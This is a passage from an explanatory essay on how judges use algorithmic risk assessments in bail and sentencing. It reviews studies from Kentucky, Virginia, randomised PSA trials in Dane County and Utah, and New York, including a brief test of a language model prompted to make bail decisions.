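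Researchers call it selective adherence when people follow a machine's advice if it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise. The behavior Stevenson infers from the Kentucky figures would be an example. Court records cannot confirm this because they show judges' decisions but not the beliefs behind them. Laboratory experiments can come closer to confirming it by giving people the same case with only the defendant's race changed.

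If judges override a uniform recommendation of release more often for one group, it will help the other group more, whatever the judges' motive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of research on judges and risk tools, reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release even though the state had introduced it as a bail reform. A statewide gap can also grow if judges follow the new default more often in counties with a larger share of white defendants. The two causes need different remedies, because closer review of individual overrides would address unequal treatment by the same judge but would do little about a county where judges overrode the recommendation for everyone.

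### Virginia's search for low-risk offenders

When Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s, its legislature asked the sentencing commission whether a risk tool could help place 25 per cent of prison-bound property and drug offenders in alternative sanctions. The resulting Nonviolent Risk Assessment applies to people who would otherwise face jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. Those who score low enough are recommended for an alternative, such as supervised probation, but the judge can still impose jail or prison.

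The recommendations also depend heavily on a policy choice about how many people should qualify for lenient treatment. Kentucky's legislature set its threshold so that nine in ten defendants qualified, while Virginia's aimed for about a quarter of offenders. The difference reflects each state's goals and the stage of the case, since Virginia's offenders had already been convicted.

In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan examined Virginia's sentencing data and found that judges' use of the risk assessment was "highly variable", although reformers had praised the state as a national model. They also surveyed judges, who disagreed about whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing at all. They note that criminal justice lacks detailed regulations on how officials should use such assessments. Whether an eligible offender received an alternative sentence therefore still depended on which judge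 heard the case.

The fullest evaluation is Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), which examines how sentencing and reoffending changed when Virginia adopted the tool. In the 2019 version, they report that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. These changes produced no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

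The programme was meant to find people who could safely stay out of prison. A score too high for diversion was supposed to leave the sentence recommended by the guidelines unchanged, but some judges evidently treated it as a reason for a harsher one. The limits in *Loomis* rely on a similar separation between diverting offenders and setting the length of a sentence. Virginia's experience suggests that judges who have been told an offender is high risk find it hard to ignore this when they set the length.

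The finding of "no detectable" gain does not rule out a small one. The 2019 version reports "no robust evidence" of a decline in reoffending, so any benefit was too small or too unstable for the data to establish. That is still a poor result for a programme that other states regarded as a model. The Washington Informer reported that 28 states were using similar algorithms.

### Leniency for young offenders

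Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long regarded it as a reason for mercy. A defendant's youth can therefore raise his risk score and also persuade a judge to give him a lighter sentence. In the bail example, the 21-year-old shoplifter's age added two points to his score, but his lawyer would mention it in his favour at a sentencing hearing.

Virginia's judges mostly agreed with the lawyer. Stevenson and Doleac found that the judges systematically diverted young offenders from prison despite their higher risk of reoffending. The researchers attribute this to the long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor, not to a mistaken belief that young people are safer. This helps explain the disappointing results, since a risk tool can contribute less if judges decline to act on age, one of its most important predictors.

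These decisions may have been correct under sentencing law, though a researcher who assumed that judges were only trying to predict crime would count every one as an error. A 19-year-old may deserve a lighter sentence because he is less to blame, whatever his risk of reoffending. The law leaves the decision to a person to allow for overrides like this. But the legislature adopted the tool to save prison places without harming public safety, and nobody seems to have settled in advance what a judge should do when that aim conflicted with leniency for the young.

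Judicial discretion is only part of Stevenson and Doleac's explanation. They also point to the limits of prediction, writing that even in the best circumstances, risk predictions account for only a tiny fraction of the differences in who reoffends. They report that the tool did not reduce racial disparities either.

### Simulating full compliance

To find out how much the judges' choices mattered, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every judge had strictly followed the recommendations. Such a simulation replaces each actual sentence with the recommended one, then estimates how many people would be in prison and how many would reoffend. Reoffending is harder to estimate than the number of prisoners because the simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, and there is no record of what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

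One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. In an example that again uses invented numbers, judges jail 40 of 100 offenders with identical scores and release the other 60. If 15 of those 60 reoffend, or a quarter, the assumption implies that 10 of the 40 jailed offenders would have reoffended if released.

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the judges jailed those 40. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge has and an algorithm lacks into useful information, such as a gang tattoo or real remorse, and noise, such as the judge's own fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. If the judges were reacting to noise, the jailed group would be no more dangerous than the released one, and 10 would be about right. If they had noticed real warning signs, the true figure might be 16, and the assumption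 would make strict compliance look safer than it is.

Judges favoured young offenders, so the people they released at any given score were certainly younger, on average, than the people they jailed. An older offender with the same score must have received points for something other than age, probably a longer criminal record. The assumption holds only if the tool weighs youth against criminal history correctly.

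Strict compliance would also have ended judges' leniency towards young defendants, because the recommendations take no account of lesser blame. A count of crimes and prison places does not include that loss. A legislature that wanted to keep the leniency could instruct the tool's designers to leave age out of the score, though the predictions would be less accurate. The leniency would then at least apply to every young defendant instead of depending on the judge. Researchers have needed other methods to find out whether judges' departures from the recommendations in general do better or worse than an algorithm alone.

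### Choosing when to mention the score

Administrative data show how often judges departed from a recommendation but not why. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about how they used risk scores in pretrial hearings. The judges invoked the scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions on defendants.

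Esthappan traces this to several conflicting pressures. Judges have heavy caseloads and few resources. The law requires them to protect the public and also to impose the least restrictive conditions they can. They have to follow the law while the public watches for mistakes. A score gives them a quick and respectable reason for a decision that would otherwise need a longer defence. Esthappan warns that the tools contain so much measurement error that relying on them in this way may damage the legitimacy of the judges' decisions.

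Esthappan's findings complicate Albright's account of blame. In Kentucky the recommendation seems to have protected lenient judges from blame, whereas the judges Esthappan interviewed used scores to justify severity. Both can be true if judges tend to cite whichever part of an assessment supports the decision they want to defend. Interviews cannot show how common this is, since judges may misremember or tidy up their reasons, but they do show that a judge can mention a score on the record without having been influenced by it. Judge Horne in Wisconsin likewise mentioned a score and denied that it had made any difference.

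This makes the written record a weak safeguard. In Kentucky, the court data do not show what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone, and the law accepted "flight risk" as a sufficient reason for an override. A supervisor who wanted to know why black defendants at moderate risk received money bail more often would have found only that phrase in the file, and it could have appeared in a white defendant's file too. Virginia's judges had a better reason for many of their overrides, but their leniency towards young defendants became visible only when outside researchers compared thousands of sentences. Courts could make such comparisons themselves every year, by judge, age and race, and ask for an explanation of large differences.

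## Wisconsin and Utah: bail scores tested by random assignment

Kentucky and Virginia each changed their rules statewide, so researchers had to work out what else might have changed at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide which cases come with a risk score. The two groups of defendants are then alike on average, so a large difference in how judges treat them can be attributed to the score. A team based mainly at Harvard has run such trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four counties in Utah. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Wisconsin trial as the first in a real court to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the PSA's development, also helped to fund the research.

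### Even and odd case numbers

In Dane County, a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. The same judge therefore decided some cases with the PSA and some without it. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

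The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, which was in every file. At the hearing, the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court that costs the defendant nothing. As in Kentucky, some defendants pay their bail and go home. Others sign the promise but stay in jail because immigration officers have asked the jail to hold them.

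Utah's judges had much less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that they made the first decision from a written file that they read online, and ruled at the same time on whether the police had had grounds for the arrest. The file contained the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two long. Judges could also search criminal records online, and in about half the cases they received the PSA. There was no hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer could add or dispute anything. The trial randomly assigned defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. It left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

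Defendants in Utah could not tell whether the judge had seen a score. This helped the experiment, because the score could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. In Dane County, a judge who announced a high score in court might have frightened the defendant into behaving well. But Utah's process was bad for accountability, because there was no hearing at which anyone could challenge a score.

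Both trials could understate the tool's influence. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may learn which criminal records go with high scores and apply that knowledge to the cases without it. The researchers analysed only each person's first arrest during the study, so a judge could not rely on remembering a defendant's earlier score but could still learn the general pattern.

### Judging decisions whose outcomes are hidden

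It is hard to check whether a judge's bail decisions were right because we can't observe how defendants given bail would have behaved if released without it. This is called the selective labels problem. It applies to defendants who paid bail as well as those who stayed in jail, since someone who paid may have behaved well only to get his money back. The problem is worse than ordinary missing data because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are missing, and he tends to set bail for the people he considers most dangerous. Defendants released without bail are therefore a poor guide to how the rest would have behaved.

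Random assignment doesn't recover the missing outcomes, but it does make it possible to tell whether the judge made more or fewer mistakes with the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out the argument, which has four steps:

1. Chance formed the two groups, so the share of people who would be rearrested if released is the same in both, apart from sampling error. Nobody knows what that share is.
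2. The judge either releases each of these people, which is a false negative, or requires bail, which is a correct decision.
3. Researchers can count the false negatives. If there is one fewer per hundred cases when the judge has the PSA, there must be one more correct bail decision, because the two add up to the same total in both groups.
4. The same reasoning applies to people who would not be rearrested. If the judge releases more of them, he must be requiring unnecessary bail from fewer of them.

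The table shows this with invented numbers for 100 cases in each group.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested (false negatives) | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Released, not rearrested | 55 | 59 | +4 |
| Bail, would have been rearrested | hidden | hidden | +1 |
| Bail, would not have been rearrested (false positives) | hidden | hidden | −4 |

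Suppose 30 people in each group would be rearrested if released. Correct bail decisions rise from 10 to 11, and unnecessary ones fall from 15 to 11. If the number is 24 instead, correct decisions rise from 4 to 5 and unnecessary ones fall from 21 to 17. Either way, the score adds one correct decision and removes four unnecessary ones, so it prevents five errors per hundred cases. Researchers can calculate this without knowing how many errors the judge makes in total.

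The argument does not require researchers to know why the judge released one person and not another. This matters in Dane County, where lawyers gave the judge information that the researchers' data did not include. Studies of bail decisions without random assignment need further assumptions to account for such missing information.

### Little influence and no measurable gain in Dane County

The Dane County results cover 1,891 first arrests. The table below is based on counts in an earlier version of the paper, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) released under the same title. Staff calculated the PSA in every case, so the data show how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation he had not seen.

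| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released when the PSA recommended release | 85% | 89% |
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70 per cent of cases when he had not seen them, either by coincidence or because both reflected the same criminal record. Showing him the PSA raised agreement by less than six percentage points, to 75.5 per cent, so that figure alone could overstate how much he relied on it. He still overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

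The judge required cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when the PSA recommended against it. Overall, he required it about as often as before, but from a slightly different set of people. This could have been an improvement if he had replaced mistaken decisions with correct ones.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the judge made better decisions with the PSA. The differences in false positives, false negatives and total errors between decisions made with and without it were too small to distinguish from chance. This was true for new arrests and, in the earlier version of the paper, for missed court dates and new violent arrests. They also looked separately at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail, where a good override means releasing someone who then stays out of trouble. The judge was not measurably better at this when he had the PSA.

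The four steps above can be applied to counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data. Without the PSA, the judge released 211 people who were rearrested and 494 who were not. With it, he released 202 who were rearrested and 503 who were not. As shares of each group, false negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points and false positives by 0.7, so total errors fell by just under 2 points. But a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the trial could not have shown whether the PSA prevented a useful number of mistakes or caused some. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records, which may narrow the range, but "relatively precise" still seems too strong a description of their estimates.

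The figures are also provisional, because they come from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial and cover about 40 per cent of its cases. The 2025 paper still used these interim data, almost six years after the last case entered the trial, and presented the results as an illustration of its method. Some of the outcome data also changed between papers. The share of defendants recorded as missing court was 29 per cent in the first paper and 18 per cent in the 2024 version.

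Imai and colleagues found hints that the judge used the PSA differently for men and women, although sex is not one of the tool's inputs. When the judge had the PSA, the share of women who had to post cash bail fell from 21 to 16 per cent, while the share of men rose from 26 to 28 per cent. The researchers call this evidence "potentially suggestive", which seems fair because only 74 women in the sample had to post bail. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

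Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for cases where the PSA would be worth showing and found a small group of defendants who had a violence flag and relatively high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests. Showing the PSA only in those cases would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. A county would have to decide whether that reduction was worth the cost of scoring everyone.

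### Replacing the judge with the score or a language model

No court in the trial let the PSA decide by itself, but the data show how often that would have changed the decision. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA, he released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail and required bail from 89 people for whom it recommended release. In the other 659 cases, the decision would have been the same.

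Researchers know what the 195 did after release, but not what the 89 would have done. Suppose, for example, that 130 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Following the PSA would have meant unnecessary bail for those 130, and would have spared at most 89 other people from it. The PSA would therefore have produced at least 41 more false positives than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done. Total errors are harder to compare without those missing outcomes. In this example, the PSA could have made anywhere from 24 fewer mistakes than the judge to 154 more.

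Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this calculation by combining both halves of the trial to narrow the range. They found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and that the difference in false negatives was generally too small to distinguish from chance. For non-white defendants, the PSA would also have made more errors in total.

Whether the judge was better depends on how one weighs the two errors. For new arrests, the researchers could say with confidence that the judge did better only if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is rearrested. Below that ratio, the result was inconclusive. For new violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. They never found the PSA better, even at ratios as low as 0.01. The paper's summary says that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance",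 which is true of unnecessary bail but overstates the evidence on total errors for new arrests.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a large language model that Meta released in April 2024. They prompted it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it 12 facts about each defendant, taken from the information used for the PSA. They instructed it to choose cash bail if the risks of missed hearings or new crimes were too high, and release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. It had to answer with a 0 or a 1 and then give an explanation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that its decisions were harsher than the judge's in every group of defendants they examined, with many more false positives and more errors overall.

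This test used one model and one prompt, and it does not show how the models available in 2026 would perform. The prompt did not specify the county's rearrest rate or what level of risk was "too high", so the model had to use its own threshold. It also required the answer before the reasons, whereas many newer models reason before answering. The same model might have been much more lenient with a different prompt.

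The judge could also read the police account and listen to the lawyers, which neither the PSA nor Llama 3 could do. His lower rate of unnecessary bail may reflect this extra information more than better judgement. If so, the result supports keeping hearings as well as judges.

### More releases in Utah

The Utah trial, one of a series with similar designs, is about five times as large, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges' decisions were much stricter than the PSA's recommendations. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about 65 per cent of cases, while judges who did not see it released only 18 per cent of defendants. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Since the scores are calculated the same way everywhere, the difference must come from the defendants, the local rules that turn scores into recommendations, and the judges. A county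 therefore can't tell from the PSA's national record whether adopting it will put more or fewer people in jail.

Imai and colleagues give their counts as shares of all cases, so the table's figures for how often judges followed each recommendation are calculated from those shares. For example, when judges did not see the PSA, they released 13.3 per cent of all defendants in line with its recommendation and required bail from another 52.7 per cent for whom it recommended release. They therefore followed 20 per cent of its release recommendations (13.3 out of 66.0).

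| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released when the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Judge refused release when the PSA recommended against it | 85% | 84% |
| Judge released, all cases | 18% | 24% |

The PSA clearly influenced Utah's judges, and only towards leniency, although they still overrode more than seven in ten recommendations to release. The absence of a defence lawyer may be relevant, because a printout recommending release was probably the only thing in the file in the defendant's favour.

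The higher rate of agreement does not show that decisions improved, since a judge who followed some extra recommendations at random would also agree with the PSA more often. Imai and colleagues do report how many people in each group were rearrested within two years, which makes it possible to go through the four steps again. Per 1,000 cases, the results are roughly as follows:

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown | Change |
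|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Released, not rearrested | 161 | 206 | +45 |
| Total released | 183 | 236 | +53 |

Judges with the PSA spared about 45 people unnecessary bail and released about 8 more who were rearrested, so they made fewer errors overall. But most defendants in Utah were not rearrested, so almost any increase in releases would have reduced the number of errors. About 15 per cent of the additional people released were rearrested, compared with 16 per cent of all defendants in the group without the PSA. The first figure is a rough estimate based on a small difference, and the second would probably be higher if nobody had been in jail. Still, the PSA mainly led judges to release more people, with no strong sign that it helped them pick safer ones.

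Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad one considers a rearrest compared with an unnecessary bail order. Someone who considers them equally bad would accept 8 more rearrests to avoid 45 unnecessary bail orders, but someone who considers a rearrest ten times as bad would not. Imai and colleagues similarly compared decisions with and without the PSA under a wide range of weights for these harms, and the PSA generally did better more often when they assumed cash bail was more harmful.

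### What bail itself changes

All of these counts rest on the assumption that the right decision depends only on what a defendant would do if released. But in Dane County, 110 of the 481 people who had to post cash bail were rearrested anyway. Counting bail as correct for everyone who would otherwise have reoffended therefore includes cases where bail did not prevent a crime.

Imai and colleagues make the same criticism of risk scores. A score estimates the chance of trouble without bail, and judges treat a high score as a reason to require bail, but the score doesn't measure whether bail would help. The researchers sort defendants into four types by what each would do with and without bail.

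| Researchers' label | If released without bail | If bail is required |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Preventable | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Hopeless | Rearrested | Rearrested |
| Backlash | Not rearrested | Rearrested |

Bail prevents a crime only in the "preventable" cases. In the "backlash" cases it causes one, for example because someone loses his job after a few weeks in jail. A perfect risk score would give the same high number to preventable and hopeless defendants, and the same low number to safe and backlash ones.

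The researchers propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. A judge or legislature would then assign a value to each decision for each type, and the best decision would be the one with the highest expected value. These values can also account for regret, so requiring bail from a safe defendant can count as worse than requiring it from a preventable one, even though neither is rearrested.

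A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the advice could change. Two defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of rearrest if released, so a risk score would be the same for both. Bail would cut the first defendant's risk to 10 per cent and leave the second's at 30. Suppose that requiring bail does as much harm as 0.15 of a rearrest. For the first defendant, the expected harm is 0.30 with release and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 with bail, so bail is slightly better. For the second, it is 0.30 with release and 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 with bail, so release is clearly better.

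Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so researchers cannot sort individuals into the four types with certainty. Imai and colleagues avoid having to do so by restricting the value of a decision to a sum of separate terms for what happened and what would have happened. They then need to estimate only the average risk under each decision, as in the example.

Those estimates rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison of judges with and without the PSA. In Utah, PSAs were assigned at random, but judges decided who received bail. To estimate the effect of bail, the researchers must compare defendants whose files looked alike but whom judges treated differently, and assume that nothing outside the files explains the difference. Utah suits this method because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the same materials as the judges. They used a language model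 to convert the officers' statements into data for the comparison. The assumption would fail if a judge recognised a defendant's name from an earlier case, or if the conversion lost a detail that had influenced the judge.

The results depended heavily on the values chosen. In one set of calculations about missed court dates, the researchers increased the harm assigned to a missed date by someone on cash bail, which an ordinary risk score ignores. The best policy then required cash bail from substantially fewer people. The researchers have not built a triage score for any court, and building one would require officials to state how much harm they think an unnecessary bail order does. Courts that use the PSA already make that judgement when they set their release conditions, but they don't have to express it as a number.

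## Bail overrides: judges compared with the algorithm alone

The Dane County trial gave little reason to replace the judge with the PSA. The strongest case for replacement comes from New York City, where researchers trained their own algorithm on past bail cases and estimated that it would have made much better decisions than the judges did. Another team studied a city that already used a risk tool and found that most judges worsened the results when they overrode it. Both teams relied on the court rota rather than a randomised trial. Which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is on duty, and some judges release many more people than others.

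### Lenient and strict judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates. They call missed court dates "crime" for convenience, so readers can easily misread their headline results.

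Judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and 15 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. Judges' decisions differed most from the algorithm's ratings for the 1 per cent of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

That alone does not show bad judgement, because a judge might recognise the risk and still think jail too harsh. Differences in leniency help separate the two explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court, so jailing ten more people prevented three missed dates. The algorithm can instead pick the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. If six of those ten missed court, detaining them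 would have left only 12 missed dates. Researchers can check court records for what the ten did, because the lenient judge released them all.

Kleinberg and colleagues did this with five groups of judges, from the most lenient to the strictest. The table compares the two most lenient groups.

| Starting from the people released by the most lenient judges | Additional defendants detained | Fall in missed court dates |
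|---|---|---|
| What the next most lenient judges achieved | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, detaining as many people | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, preventing as many missed dates | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have made all of their additional detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest were lower-risk defendants. A greater willingness to detain cannot explain this, because a judge who simply wanted to detain more people would start with the riskiest.

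The comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing things the records leave out. If lenient judges were better at this, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and the judges' skill would make the algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it.

### The simulated gains

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious exercise, in which the algorithm decides every case. Citing the version published in 2018, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people released, or reduce the number of people detained by up to 41.9 per cent with the same crime rate. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance describes the first figure more precisely in a digest, as 24.7 per cent fewer failures to appear and 11.1 per cent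 less crime of other types.

These results are simulated, since no New York judge released or detained anyone on the algorithm's advice. An algorithm that decided every case would also free some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the selective labels problem returns. The researchers assumed these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, then tested how much the results changed if the jailed group was more dangerous. The gains held up qualitatively even under fairly extreme assumptions, but they are less certain than the results of comparing lenient and strict judges.

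The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the algorithm. Kentucky's judges overrode more than half of the release recommendations, so a court that only showed judges the predictions should expect a smaller benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such predictions as an aid, and presented their figures as a measure of the possible gain, not a plan to automate decisions.

The result is more impressive because New York's judges already had some statistical help, a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist covering such things as a local address and open cases. The researchers also found that the algorithm could have reduced crime by 18.8 per cent or detention by 24.5 per cent among felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where they counted both missed court dates and new arrests.

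The algorithm predicted about as well as ordinary pretrial tools. Its AUC was 0.707, within the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for such tools. Even a standard regression model did better than the judges, although the gains from machine learning were about 25 per cent larger. Much of the improvement was therefore possible because the judges ranked defendants inconsistently.

To investigate that inconsistency, the researchers trained another model to predict what judges would decide. Releasing people in the order this model predicted did better than the judges' own decisions, even though the model could not see the defendant or hear anything said in court. If those impressions had helped the judges, they should have done better than the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the errors depended on the current charge: judges tended to release high-risk people arrested for something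 minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

### Mistakes that no preference can explain

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled data from many judges and assumed that the judges all wanted roughly the same thing. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York's judges one at a time and made weaker assumptions. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

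His test looks for cases where a judge has ranked defendants' risk in the wrong order. Suppose a judge releases a group of men with several missed court dates, and 40 per cent of them miss court again. She detains another group with cleaner records. Nobody knows how many of the detained men would have missed court, but the records of similar men released by other judges put the figure at 25 per cent at most. She has therefore released the riskier group and jailed the safer one. Neither strictness nor private information about the detained men can justify this, because even the highest possible figure for them is below 40 per cent.

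The test still needs an assumption about what judges' preferences can depend on. In one version, they can depend on a defendant's race, but earlier missed court dates can affect a judge's decision only as evidence of risk. Without some such assumption, a researcher could explain any pattern of decisions by inventing a preference to fit it.

The estimate of 20 per cent is a minimum, because some of the other 80 per cent may also have made mistakes that the data could not prove. An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), found that the mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were.

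### Overriding a tool already in use

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a locally developed risk tool that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had used since the mid-2000s, whereas only researchers ran the New York algorithm. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gives people separate scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and new arrests, and recommends detention only for those who score 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, and 18 per cent of all recommendations.

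A judge may override the tool because she ranks defendants differently or because she wants to release more or fewer people. Only a difference in ranking tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of her defendants, they asked how often the 85 per cent with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

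That calculation includes people she detained. To estimate how they would have behaved, the researchers took everyone at or below a given score and plotted a point for each judge, with her release rate on the horizontal axis and the misconduct rate of the people she released on the vertical axis. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges released the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually did not have to extend the line far.

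By this measure, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. Only 10 per cent did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 and 10 per cent figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

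The comparison with random release is the weakest of these results. Its margin of error runs from about 41 to 97 per cent of judges, and a rough check raises further doubt. The extended lines put the misconduct rate at 13.8 per cent for people the tool would release and 14.7 per cent for everyone, which implies about 19 per cent for people it would detain. But the people in that last group whom judges actually released had a rate of about 29 per cent. Both figures can be right only if judges jailed the safer members of the group and released the more dangerous ones. Or the estimate for everyone may be about 1.5 points too low, which is within its margin of error. In that case, the average judge would do slightly better than random release.

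The evidence that most judges do worse than the tool is stronger. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, close to the share the tool recommended releasing, so the comparison depends mainly on the 13.8 per cent estimate. The defendants judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent.

### What the better judges noticed

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They seem to have made better use of the rest of the assessment report, which included details of the charge, where the defendant lived, and any warnings from the pretrial officer. In one report, the officer noted that the defendant was homeless, posed a threat to a victim or the community, and showed signs of mental illness, none of which the tool's scores took into account.

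Angelova and colleagues repeated the New York experiment of predicting judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the predictions of their own decisions, which suggests that information the tool lacked helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to the officer's warnings. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment. In a survey, they gave more importance than the weaker judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

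These contrasts are only suggestive. To have enough judges to compare, the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90 per cent. The group could therefore include a judge who was 80 per cent likely to be worse, which probably obscures what good judges do. The survey also shows only what judges say they consider.

### Why the PSA looked worse in Dane County

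The randomised trial in Dane County seems to contradict these studies, because following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The most important difference is the release rate. Kleinberg and Angelova held it constant, so their algorithms could outperform judges only by selecting lower-risk defendants for release. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's recommendations without adjustment, and the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it.

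An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 defendants, 20 would get into trouble if released.

| Who decides | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Released and got into trouble | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Tool, detaining as many as the judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Tool, using a stricter local cut-off | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 |

The tool ranks people better than the judge does in both rows, but it makes more errors than he does with the stricter cut-off. A county whose tool does worse than its judges might be able to fix most of the problem by changing the matrix.

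The studies also define a strict decision differently. The Dane County researchers counted any cash bail as strict, even if the defendant paid and went home. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant who paid as released. A judge who sets bail low enough for defendants to pay would look harsher by the first definition than by the second.

Differences in hearings may also help explain the results. Unlike Dane County's judge, those in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the report before the hearing began. Their hearings were by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender contributed little. Those judges therefore had fewer chances to learn information that the tool had not used. Dane County's judge may also have been unusually good, like the 10 per cent of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who outperformed the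 tool.

The algorithm's sophistication probably matters less. The mid-Atlantic tool is a simple points scale, yet it predicted almost as well as the kind of machine-learning model that Kleinberg and colleagues used. The points scale did have the advantage of local data and regular updates, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere.

### The argument over replacement

Consistency is the best argument for letting an algorithm decide. In the mid-Atlantic city, the most lenient judges released over 95 per cent of defendants and the strictest just above 70 per cent, so a person's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty. An algorithm can still be biased, but it would treat two people with the same record the same way and would not become harsher because of the previous day's case. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends algorithms as a remedy for human bias, has speculated that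 judges overreact to the current charge because of availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily.

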